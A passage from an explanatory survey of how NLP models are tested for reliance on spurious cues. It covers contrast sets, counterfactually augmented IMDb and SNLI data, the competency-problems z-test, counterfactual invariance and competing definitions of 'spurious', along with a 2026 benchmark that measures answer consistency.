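The model labeled "large" is the smaller of the two. Its accuracy is about the same in all three rows, but its consistency is 15 points higher for paraphrases than for scope and removal edits. A paraphrase preserves the label, so repeating the previous answer gives either two right answers or two wrong ones. When the edit changes the correct answer, repeating the previous one gives exactly one right answer. The lower consistency on scope and removal therefore suggests that the smaller model, like the parser, often gives the same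 answer regardless of the edit, while the 3B model does so much less often.

When Johnson and Marasović scored all four versions together, the smaller model's relative consistency was 99.9%, because the easy paraphrase pairs outweighed the others. So a benchmark that mixes label-preserving and label-changing edits can give a high overall score to a model that mostly ignores negation.

### Being right every time

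By 2025, many evaluations of general-purpose models had moved from label-changing edits to repeated and reworded questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most models gave different answers to different paraphrases of the same benchmark question. Several models were highly consistent, but often with low accuracy. Contrast consistency gives no credit for consistently wrong answers, because it requires every answer in a group to be correct.

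*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies that requirement to models that would get close to full marks on an ordinary test. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. Of the prompts, 316 include an image and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

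The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed question and three close variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Unlike those in a contrast set, they need not change the correct answer. The scoring is also stricter, because a model has to answer all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, and a single mistake in 16 answers fails the family.

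The five best of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try. On the stricter measure, the share of families passed, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They solved every family when one success in four attempts was enough, so they had the necessary abilities but used them unreliably. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of prompts right on a single try and passed 92.4% of families. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

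Part of this gap follows from arithmetic. If a model with 97.8% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that, so its errors are concentrated in a few families.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with image prompts than with text and symbols.

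Kelly and colleagues departed from Gardner's rule against using a model to choose questions. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The scores therefore do not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the selection removed questions that all five models answered correctly in all four attempts. The selection may also favor or penalize newer models, depending on how closely their weaknesses resemble those of the five. The benchmark's developers keep 432 of the prompts private, which makes it harder for companies to train on them.

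People do less well on this benchmark than its name suggests. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the 96% to 98% of the five best models. If errors are independent, a person with this accuracy would get all four prompts in a family right only about 68% of the time, even with one attempt at each. People's mistakes may well be slips that they would correct on a second look, but the single-attempt figure doesn't show that they would meet the 16-answer standard.

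## Counterfactually augmented data as a test

Contrast sets are small because they need expert time. A year before contrast sets were introduced, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to make thousands of similar label-changing edits. The original dataset plus the edited copies is called counterfactually augmented data. Kaushik and colleagues mainly wanted to train models that generalize better to new kinds of text. The edited copies also work as a test, because each should differ from its original only in the words that had to change for another label to apply.

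### Instructions, checks and cost

Kaushik and colleagues recruited the editors through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The editors had to live in the United States and have completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 97%. For sentiment analysis, the researchers used IMDb, a dataset of 50,000 film reviews. They left out the longest fifth, drew 2,500 reviews, half positive and half negative, and showed each to two workers along with the opposite label. The workers had to make a few changes so that the new label fit and the review stayed coherent. The researchers also instructed them, "Do not change any portions of the passage unnecessarily."

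In one review, "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" became "one of the wildest", and the rating went from 3 to 8 stars out of 10. Some edits were less direct. One worker changed a claim that the world of Atlantis "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to make the praise sarcastic.

Over four weeks the researchers inspected every revision and rejected about 2% because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision. For each of the other 2,440 they kept one revision at random, which gave 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

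The NLI task started from 2,500 SNLI pairs. Some workers rewrote only the hypothesis, once for each of the two labels that did not apply, and others rewrote only the premise. For example, the premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". A worker changed "woman" to "person" in the premise, which made the pair neutral.

Three other workers then checked each edited pair, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They discarded about 9% of the data and kept an original pair only if all four of its edited versions were valid. This left 9,064 edited pairs, half with a new premise and half with a new hypothesis. The test set has 800 of each.

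Some of the published labels are doubtful. In one example, the premise "A woman is cutting something with scissors" became "A woman is reading something about scissors", and the label for the hypothesis "A woman uses a tool" changed from entailment to contradiction. But someone reading about scissors could also be using a tool, so "neutral" seems better.

Workers earned $0.65 for each revision and $0.15 for each check. Revising took about five minutes for a review and four for an NLI sentence. The collection cost $10,778.14 in total, or a little under a dollar for each edited example in the final data.

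### Film reviews before and after editing

Kaushik and colleagues trained several sentiment models and tested each on the 488 original reviews and their 488 revisions. The simplest was a support vector machine (SVM), which here gives every word a weight and adds the weights up. The Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that reads the words in order. These are three of the five models, with accuracy in percent:

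| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both versions of the 1,707 | 83.7 | 87.3 | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

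The SVM trained on 1,707 original reviews does no better than guessing on test reviews that workers have edited. BERT's accuracy drops by only about five points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT benefits from pretraining on much more text, where the spurious patterns in IMDb may not hold.

Editors have no reason to change a spurious cue, so it is the same in both versions of a review. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that a model that relies only on such cues cannot label both versions correctly.

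Accuracy limits the possible values of contrast consistency, and also of how often a model gave both versions of a review the same label and so got exactly one right. This happened in between 29% and 69% of pairs for the SVM trained on 1,707 original reviews, and in between 5% and 30% for BERT trained on the same reviews.

This shows undersensitivity, but the cause may not be a spurious cue. If a worker changes only some of the many opinions in a long review, an SVM that adds up the words may still predict the old label, even though every word it counts expresses a real opinion. The SVM will also tend to miss sarcasm that depends on a pair of quotation marks. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that incomplete edits are likely when workers rely on simple patterns to flip the label.

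The workers did not agree on which words mattered. For each review, Kaushik and colleagues divided the number of positions that both workers had changed by the number that at least one had changed. This ratio averaged 25.5% overall, 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens and 16.2% for the longest ones.

### NLI and the model that never sees the premise

The NLI results make a stronger case, because the hypothesis-only models from the first section provide a comparison. Such a model cannot respond to a new premise at all. The table gives its accuracy in percent next to that of BERT:

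| Model | Training pairs | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | none | 34.7 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| Hypothesis-only Bi-LSTM | 500,000 original | 69.0 | 15.4 | 53.2 |
| BERT | 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| BERT | 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| BERT | 3,300 with revised premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |

On revised premises, the hypothesis-only model had less than half the accuracy of random guessing. As with HANS, a score this far below chance suggests that a cue misled the model, not just that the examples were difficult.

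The reason lies in how the data was built. Each hypothesis appears once with its original premise and twice with revised ones, and each of the three pairs has a different label. The model gives the same answer all three times. If that answer is right for the original pair, it is wrong for both revised pairs. If it is wrong for the original, it is right for exactly one of the two. So for a model with accuracy a on the original pairs:

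accuracy on revised premises = (1 − a) ÷ 2

With a = 0.69, this gives 15.5%, almost exactly the reported 15.4%. A hypothesis-only model with higher accuracy on SNLI must therefore have lower accuracy here.

If BERT had ignored the premises and still scored 90.4% on the original pairs, the same formula implies that it would have got only 4.8% right on the revised premises. It got 54.3%, so it clearly used the premise much of the time. But its accuracy fell 36 points, compared with 16 when the workers revised the hypothesis, as expected if it also relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

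Part of the 36 points may reflect harder pairs or wrong labels. BERT reached only 66.3% on revised premises after training on 3,300 of them, but 72.2% on original pairs after training on half as many. Without human scores on the same pairs, it is hard to say how large this part is.

Revising the hypothesis weakens the cue much less. The hypothesis-only model still got 53.2% of those pairs right, far above guessing, so the new hypotheses contain many of the old artifacts. The lists of inserted words also show this. "No" is among the ten words that workers added most often when turning a hypothesis into a contradiction, and it is missing from the lists for the other labels. "Old" appears only in the lists for neutral hypotheses, where workers again added details that the caption doesn't specify. People given a target label and a few minutes seem to write much as SNLI's original workers did.

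### What the unedited words predict

For film reviews, Kaushik and colleagues looked more directly for cues in the words the editors had left unchanged. They deleted the edited passages from the training reviews, trained the models on what remained, and tested them on complete original reviews. The remaining words also appear in a coherent review with the opposite label, so a model that learned only from the opinions in a review should have learned nothing from them.

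The SVM nevertheless scored 57.8%, the Bi-LSTM 60.2% and naive Bayes, another simple word-based classifier, 59.1%. With 488 test reviews, guessing would rarely give more than about 54.5%, so the unedited words carry some information about the label. BERT scored 49.2% and a network using ELMo word representations scored 50.3%, about the same as guessing.

These effects are modest compared with the 80.0% the SVM reached with the full text. They may also overstate the role of spurious cues. Two workers often changed different words, so the text one worker left alone probably still contains opinions the other would have edited.

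The SVM's weights show some of the cues. Among the words that counted most towards "negative" were "horror", "script", "minutes" and "jesus". "Romantic", "will", "my" and "has" counted towards "positive". Reviewers in this sample evidently complained more often about horror films, although a film's genre does not determine whether a reviewer likes it.

When Kaushik and colleagues trained the SVM on both versions of every review, these words lost their influence. Suppose that "horror" appears in 100 negative and 50 positive reviews. The editors reverse each review's sentiment but keep the word, so the revised copies include 100 positive and 50 negative reviews with "horror". The combined data has 150 of each, so the word no longer helps predict the label.

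The same would happen to any word the editors never touched, even a relevant one. If they had consistently overlooked a phrase that expresses a real opinion, the combined data would have hidden that too. Whether the method hides the right words therefore depends on the editors' judgment.

### Traces of the editors

Models trained on revised reviews also fail on original ones. The SVM trained on revised reviews scored 91.2% on revised reviews but 58.3% on originals. This rules out the simplest version of the objection that revised reviews are just harder, because a model that does well on harder reviews should also do well on easier ones. The revised reviews were actually easier to learn, since an SVM trained on the same number of original reviews scored only 80.0% on originals.

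Reliance on spurious cues would explain the failure in both directions. In the revised data, "horror" leans positive, so a model trained on that data learns the reverse of the association found in ordinary reviews. The workers' editing habits would also explain the failure. The words they inserted most often to make a review positive include "great", "good", "best" and "amazing". A model could do well on the revised reviews by learning this small vocabulary, but then miss the more varied ways real reviewers express approval.

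Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers to tell original from revised text, to see whether the editors had left recognizable traces. On film reviews, BERT was correct 77.3% of the time and even the SVM was correct 67.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the drop in accuracy from original to revised reviews could therefore come from unfamiliar language.

Traces of revision were much fainter in the NLI data. There are two revised pairs for every original, so always answering "revised" gives 66.7% accuracy. BERT's accuracy at telling revised pairs from originals was 64.8% for revised premises and 69.7% for revised hypotheses. An odd writing style is therefore unlikely to explain the large fall in accuracy on revised premises.

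*Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019), whose later version covers the film reviews, identifies wording that distinguishes revised reviews from originals. Its classifier, also built on BERT, told the two apart with 79.6% accuracy, and did better on negative reviews (84.0%) than on positive ones (75.2%). "Terrible", "least", "worst" and "not" pointed to a revision, while "but" and "waste" pointed to an original. "Bad" appeared about equally often in both, but the phrases around it differed, and the classifier used it as a sign of editing.

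*Competency Problems* (2021) argues that large edited datasets are unlikely to be free of artifacts, because people introduce their own biases when they make local changes.

### Crowd workers and experts on the same reviews

Gardner and colleagues used the same 488 test reviews for their IMDb contrast sets to compare expert edits with the crowd workers' edits. Their BERT model scored 84.2% on the expert edits, while the BERT model that Kaushik and colleagues trained on 19,000 original reviews scored 88.3% on the crowd edits.

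*Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* makes the comparison cleaner by testing a single kind of model on all three versions. Accuracy is again in percent:

| Training reviews | Original | Crowd edits | Expert edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 original | 93.0 | 87.9 | 81.4 |
| 3,400 original | 92.8 | 88.7 | 82.4 |
| 1,700 original and their crowd revisions | 90.6 | 96.5 | 93.0 |
| 1,700 crowd revisions and 1,700 unrelated originals | 89.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 |

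The model trained on ordinary data loses about 5 points on the crowd edits and more than 10 on the expert edits. The human scores in the previous section suggest that this is not because the expert edits are harder to understand. The experts may instead have changed fewer words, or avoided the stock adjectives that the crowd workers used. The size of the drop depends on who does the editing, just as failure rates in CheckList depend on who writes the templates.

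Expert revisions also contain traces of editing, and the classifier trained to spot crowd revisions was only about two percentage points less accurate on them. Some expert edits produced phrases that are grammatical but that few reviewers would write. One changed "instant classic" to "instant film", and another changed "very little plot" to "very dense plot".

The last row of the table comes from an experiment on whether the pairing matters. The training set combined the crowd revisions with originals of other reviews, so it never included two versions of the same text. The model still scored 95.7% on crowd edits, less than a percentage point below the model trained on pairs. The paper concludes that much of the improvement comes from the distinctive language of the revisions.

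That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The unpaired data also combines ordinary reviews, in which "horror" leans negative, with revised ones, in which it leans positive, so the cue largely cancels out there too. Pairing also made more difference when the revisions were a small part of a larger training set. With about 19,000 originals, the model scored 94.3% on crowd edits when the training set included the originals of the revised reviews and 90.2% when it did not.

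### What "counterfactual" means here

In everyday use, a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical version requires a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes and on chance. To work out a counterfactual, one keeps the chance factors as they were, changes one variable, and recomputes the other variables.

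Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton did not fit such a model, and they say explicitly that they use the philosophy of causality without its mathematics. "Counterfactual" in their title refers to a label that applies to the edited text but not the original.

A year later, in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that the causal model behind the method was still unclear and offered two interpretations. In the first, the text causes the label, as when an annotator reads a review and marks it positive, and the editor intervenes on the features that decide the label. In the second, the reviewer's opinion causes the text, so the editor has to simulate the review the same person would have written with the opposite opinion and everything else unchanged.

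The requirement to leave "everything else unchanged" is often unclear. The survey on causal inference gives the example of converting a text from American to British English. "Colors" should become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether an author's country affects the content of the text. An instruction to avoid unnecessary changes leaves such decisions to each worker's intuition.

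The equations that Pearl's definition requires are available for text that a language model wrote, but not for a film review that a person wrote on IMDb. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) rewrites a language model as a structural causal model in which the random choices made during generation are separate variables. Researchers can then keep those choices fixed, alter the model, and see what it would have written instead.

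The crowd edits are poor simulations of what a reviewer with the opposite opinion would write. Someone who hated a film would probably have picked out other scenes and might have written half as much, while the editors were told to keep nearly everything. This matters less if the text causes the label, because an awkward review that calls a film terrible is then still negative. A model that labels it positive has made a mistake, even if no real reviewer would have written it.

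## When a correlation counts as spurious, and what edits can remove

All of these tests depend on someone's judgment about which parts of a text should affect the answer. Few people would defend a sentiment classifier that counts "horror" as a negative word. "Amazing" is a harder case because reviewers mostly use it as praise, so a classifier that treats it as a positive sign will usually be right. But a reviewer can also write "far from amazing" or "amazing how dull this gets". "Amazing" is therefore a spurious cue if the term covers any feature that predicts the label without determining the right answer.

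Two papers from 2021 propose formal definitions that give different results for this word. One uses only the statistics of the dataset, while the other depends on how a model's answer would change if the text were different.

### Competency problems

In *Competency Problems*, Matt Gardner, who also led the work on contrast sets, and six colleagues define a class of tasks in which no single feature carries any information about the label. With two labels, this means:

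p(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = 0.5 for every feature i

Here xᵢ = 1 means the text contains feature i, usually a word, and y = 1 is the positive label. With three labels, as in NLI, the probability is 1/3.

They argue that language understanding is a task of this kind because a text's meaning comes from how its words combine. A fluent speaker knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and would not judge a review by that word alone. How often reviewers use it as praise is a fact about reviewers, not about the language. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, including those for "amazing" and "horror".

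Real datasets deviate from this ideal, and the paper models the deviation as rejection sampling. In this model, a writer draws examples from an unbiased pool, in which half the texts containing "amazing" are positive. Whenever the writer draws a negative text containing "amazing", they reject it with probability r and draw again. Gardner's team claims only that many known biases produce similar data, not that people write this way.

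Of 100 texts with the word that the writer draws, all 50 positive ones stay in the dataset, along with 50 × (1 − r) of the negative ones. The share of positive texts among those with the word is therefore:

p(y = 1 | xᵢ = 1) = ½ ÷ (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1 ÷ (2 − r)

This is 0.5 if r = 0 and approaches 1 as r approaches 1. Collecting more data the same way does not help, because the share settles at 1 ÷ (2 − r) instead of 0.5.

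### How a fixed bias becomes detectable

Suppose r = 0.5, so that the writer throws back every other negative text with "amazing". Two thirds of the remaining texts with the word are then positive. In a sample of n such texts, the observed share p̂ varies around p = 2/3 with variance p(1 − p)/n, which is 2/(9n). (The formula printed in the paper contains an extra square.) To test whether the data is biased, one compares p̂ with the share p₀ expected without bias:

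z = (p̂ − p₀) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

With p̂ = 2/3 and p₀ = 1/2, this simplifies to z = √n ÷ 3.

| Texts with the word | Expected positive | Standard deviation of the share | Expected z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 15.7 points | 1 |
| 36 | 24 | 7.9 points | 2 |
| 225 | 150 | 3.1 points | 5 |
| 900 | 600 | 1.6 points | 10 |
| 3,600 | 2,400 | 0.8 points | 20 |

Testing thousands of words requires a high threshold, or chance will produce many false alarms. For SNLI's vocabulary of about 28,000 words, Gardner's team used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level (here 1%) by the number of tests. This puts the threshold at a z of about 5. A word with the example's bias has an even chance of crossing it at 225 occurrences and is almost certain to at 900.

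Weaker biases need more data to detect. With r = 0.1, the positive share is 52.6%, and z reaches the threshold at about 8,900 occurrences. With r = 0.01, it takes about 970,000. Any bias becomes statistically significant in a large enough dataset, so a significant z does not mean the word is much use to a classifier.

### Artifacts in SNLI and in parsed sentences

The word "nobody" is an extreme case. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, found it in 2,368 SNLI training pairs labeled as contradictions and 13 with other labels. With p₀ = 1/3, z is about 68.

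Earlier studies had found such words by ranking them by pointwise mutual information (PMI). When the labels are balanced, a word's PMI with a label depends only on the share of its occurrences that have that label. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, would therefore rank above one that occurs 10,000 times, 40% of them in contradictions. The z-test reverses the order, giving the rare word a score of about 2.4 and the common one about 14.

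The test therefore flagged many more words in SNLI than the earlier method suggests, including very common ones that are only slightly correlated with a label. The words with the highest z for "neutral" were "for" and "to", probably because neutral hypotheses often state a purpose. "There" had the highest z for "entailment". In a random sample of about a quarter of the data, the test found far fewer artifacts, as the formula predicts.

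Gardner's team also applied the test to the English Web Treebank, a collection of parsed sentences. Each feature was a verb paired with a preposition, such as "go" and "for", and the label was whether the prepositional phrase belonged to the verb or to a noun. Many of the pairs in the parsing contrast sets had a z above or close to the threshold. This could explain the parser's low contrast consistency, since a parser that had learned the usual attachment for each pair would ignore the edited words.

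One of the flagged combinations is "have" with "of". In "we have a lot of projects", the phrase "of projects" attaches to "lot", and in modern English "of" rarely attaches to "have". The paper doesn't count this combination as an artifact because grammar nearly determines the answer. This exception is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of English that the statistical definition leaves out.

### From the data to the model

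To test whether models had learned these correlations, Gardner's team gave them single-word inputs, once with the word as the premise and an empty hypothesis, and once the other way round. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 with the lowest. The table shows how much more probability the model gave the label for the high-z words than for the low-z words.

| Training data | Label | Difference in probability |
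|---|---|---|
| SNLI | entailment | 14.7 points |
| SNLI | neutral | 7.9 points |
| SNLI | contradiction | 12.5 points |
| RTE | entailment | 2.2 points |

RTE is an older NLI dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, which may be why the effect is smaller there. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the paper acknowledges, and a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

Serrano and her co-authors avoided this problem by using real test examples. They took the 50 words most strongly correlated with each label and split the examples containing them by whether they had the word's usual label. A model that doesn't use the words should be equally accurate on both groups. A large RoBERTa trained on SNLI or on Quora's duplicate questions was more accurate on examples with the usual label (p < 10⁻¹⁶). Some of the gap may exist because examples with a different label are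 harder.

*UNMASK* uses edits to test whether a classifier depends on individual patterns that correlate with a label. In MultiNLI, for example, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and the software checks whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. BERT depended on nine of ten patterns tested this way and RoBERTa on six. The test did not show that sentiment classifiers depended on any of the patterns that correlated with the label. A significant z is therefore a reason to test a model for a shortcut, but it doesn't establish that the model has one.

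### When edits remove an artifact

*Competency Problems* also works out when editing can remove an artifact. Editors take examples from a biased dataset, change them and assign new labels. Consider only the edited texts that contain a given word, and let

- e be the share of them in which the editor added the word, and
- s be the share in which the edit changed the label, which the paper calls edit sensitivity.

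The word was already in the original in a share 1 − e of cases, and those originals were positive with probability 1 ÷ (2 − r). The other originals lacked the word, so under the sampling model they were balanced. Before the edit, the probability of a positive label was therefore:

q = (1 − e) ÷ (2 − r) + e ÷ 2

The edit then reverses the label with probability s:

p′ = q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s

Subtracting ½ and simplifying gives the bias that remains:

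p′ − ½ = (1 − 2s) × (1 − e) × r ÷ (2(2 − r))

The last part, r ÷ (2(2 − r)), is the original bias. It disappears from the edited texts only if r = 0, e = 1 or s = ½. If r = 0, there was no bias to remove. For e to be 1 for every word, an edit would have to replace every word of the original, and it would no longer be an edit. That leaves s = ½, so in practice about half of the edits should change the label.

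The formula describes only the edited texts, so its result seems to conflict with the usual practice of changing the label every time. In the example with r = 0.5, the original bias is 1/6. If the editors always change the label and leave the word alone (s = 1, e = 0), the positive share among the edited texts is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. The artifact is as large as before but in the opposite direction. If a dataset contains each original together with its edited copy, the shares of 2/3 and 1/3 average to 1/2. This is how "horror" lost its influence when Kaushik and colleagues trained on both versions of every review.

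Gardner's team compared the BoolQ and IMDb contrast sets. For BoolQ, the median word had an edit sensitivity of 0.43. Many words in the original questions correlated with the answer, but almost none in the edited questions did. On IMDb, every edit changed the label, so every word had a sensitivity of 1, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals. Both results match the formula. However, the edited BoolQ set is small, and a word that occurs only a few times can appear mostly with one answer without the correlation reaching statistical significance.

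The derivation also assumes that words are independent, and that whether an edit changes the label is unrelated to which words it adds or removes. Editors constantly violate the second assumption, since they change labels by making replacements such as "awful" for "amazing". The paper acknowledges that no human editing can meet these assumptions and treats the result as a guideline. It recommends monitoring the edits and running the z-test on the resulting data.

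Edits may also help in a way the formula does not capture. The gaps that contrast sets fill in test data exist in training data too, so a model biased toward simple rules may learn one whose output rarely changes. Adding an edited copy of a training example with a different label eliminates some of those rules, even if the edited dataset has artifacts of its own.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from tests like CheckList's invariance tests. Let Z be a property that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre, and let X(z) be the text that would exist if Z had the value z and everything else were the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

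f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

An invariance test checks this condition for a few edits. Checking it for every text would require the texts that people would have written under other circumstances, which ordinary datasets do not contain. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived a consequence of invariance that researchers can check in an ordinary dataset. This consequence, which they call a signature, depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

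In both cases, an invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that Z does not affect. The cases differ in how this part is related to Z.

When a model predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get, the text causes the label, because people read the review and then vote. Suppose that people who buy books write more cheerful reviews than other customers and vote more generously. Sentiment then correlates with votes, but the part of the text that sentiment does not affect, such as practical detail about the product, does not correlate with sentiment. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment should therefore give the same distribution of predictions for cheerful and gloomy reviews.

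If reviewers form an opinion and then write it down, the star rating a model tries to predict from a film review is a cause of the review's text. Let Z be the genre, and suppose that 70% of reviews of romantic comedies are positive but only 40% of reviews of horror films are. The words that express an opinion indicate the rating, so they also correlate with genre. Even a perfect predictor that ignored genre would call 70% of the romantic comedy reviews and 40% of the horror reviews positive. Requiring it to call the same share positive in both genres would force it to make mistakes. The predictions need to have the same distribution across genres only among reviews with the same rating.

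| Causal direction | Example | Signature of an invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Text causes label, and a common cause links Z and the label | Helpful votes, with Z = sentiment | f(X) is independent of Z |
| Label causes text | Star rating, with Z = genre | f(X) is independent of Z among texts with the same label |

Comparing only reviews with the same label would be a mistake in the helpfulness example. If a gloomy review gets many votes, something other than its sentiment must have attracted them, so among reviews with many votes the gloomy ones will tend to be more detailed. A predictor that used only detail would then appear to depend on sentiment. If the correlation comes from how the sample was selected instead of from a common cause, the same-label comparison can be right even when the text causes the label. This requires that, once Z is known, the unaffected part contains everything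 in the text that bears on the label.

### Training towards the signature

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for violating one signature or the other. In an artificial test, they attached a meaningless suffix to "the" and "and" in Amazon clothing reviews, turning "the" into "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy", and made the suffix correlate with the star rating. The same-label penalty is the right one for this data because the reviewer's rating causes the text. When the model was trained with it, switching the suffix changed only 1.4% of predictions. The best result with the other penalty was 2.8%, and making that penalty strong enough to have much effect also reduced accuracy.

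They then used sentiment as the property to ignore in two more natural tasks, predicting helpful votes and predicting whether a product had the tag "Clothing". They tested the models by replacing positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions more stable in both tasks, while the wrong penalty made the clothing model less stable than no penalty.

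The matching penalty also helped when the correlation between sentiment and label changed after training. An ordinary model predicting helpful votes did worse than guessing once the correlation had reversed, whereas models with the matching penalty lost much less accuracy. Those models were slightly less accurate on data like the training set, where the shortcut still worked.

On MultiNLI, the property to ignore was the presence of a negation word. Here too the label causes the text, because workers wrote a hypothesis for a label they had been given. The same-label penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation but slightly reduced overall accuracy. The other penalty brought no improvement.

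These results are encouraging, but the signature is weaker than invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that no amount of statistical independence guarantees even a minimum level of invariance. For example, a predictor could call half the reviews in each of two genres positive, but give the opposite answer for every review if its genre were changed. Its predictions would be independent of genre, yet it would fail every invariance test. Data on real texts cannot rule this out, so testers still need edited pairs.

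They also proved that when all the variables are discrete, invariant predictors are almost always limited to inputs that Z does not affect. If Z affects all of them, the only invariant predictor gives the same answer every time. A predictor that is invariant to an actor's name can still use most of a review, since the name takes up only a few words. But a film's genre shapes much of a review, so full invariance to genre might leave the predictor very little to use.

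### Is "amazing" a spurious cue?

Under counterfactual invariance, whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on which property the analyst wants the model to ignore. A model that predicts a review's star rating should use the word "amazing", which expresses the reviewer's opinion, even if it should ignore genre or actors. If the model instead predicts helpful votes and should ignore sentiment, the same word in the same review should not affect its prediction.

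*Competency Problems* does not depend on the analyst's choice in this way, but it does distinguish between purposes. It accepts that "amazing" is useful for making a sentiment classifier accurate. The word is misleading only in a test of whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment, because a model can use it to get the right answer without understanding the sentence. That is a good reason for such a test to include many reviews in which "amazing" does not mean praise, but a weaker reason to call the correlation spurious in general.

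*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) showed that neither definition implies the other. If 70% of pizza reviews and 30% of sushi reviews are positive, "pizza" carries information about the label, although replacing it with "sushi" would not change the reviewer's opinion. In a dataset that contains "is great", "isn't great", "is disappointing" and "isn't disappointing" equally often, no single word carries information about the label, yet changing either word in a phrase reverses the label.

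The second dataset also shows how demanding the competency condition is, since reviewers would have to negate half of what they write to meet it. Eisenstein concludes that almost no natural text will meet the condition, so it can't separate the harmful correlations from the rest. He recommends concentrating on words like "pizza", which correlate with the label even though changing them would not change the right answer. "Amazing" is not such a word, since it is much harder to imagine a group of reviewers who use it as an insult than a group who dislike pizza. This approach requires someone who knows the task well enough to say which changes matter.

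Joshi, Pan and He reached a similar conclusion by asking how a feature affects the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) defines a feature's probability of necessity as the chance that replacing the feature changes the label, and its probability of sufficiency as the chance that adding it produces the label. A director's name scores low on both. "Not" in an NLI hypothesis scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model has to use it but should not rely on it alone. "Amazing" is closer to "not" than to the director's name, since replacing it will often change the sentiment.

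A tester can swap a director's name, but has to keep a necessary feature and change the words around it, which introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues compared models' accuracy on two sets of non-entailed pairs with high word overlap, one from HANS and one from MultiNLI. A large RoBERTa model got 56.2% right on HANS and 93.6% on MultiNLI, while BERT got 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so some of the errors on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar. But the MultiNLI pairs may be too easy, because the negation shortcut gives the right answer for many of them.

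Researchers do not agree on what "spurious" means. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers, many of which gave more than one reason for objecting to a correlation. In 44% of the papers, the objection was that the correlation would not hold on new data, in 36% that it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it was harmful, and in 18% that a person would not use it. Only 4% relied on a causal definition.

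### The limits of balancing

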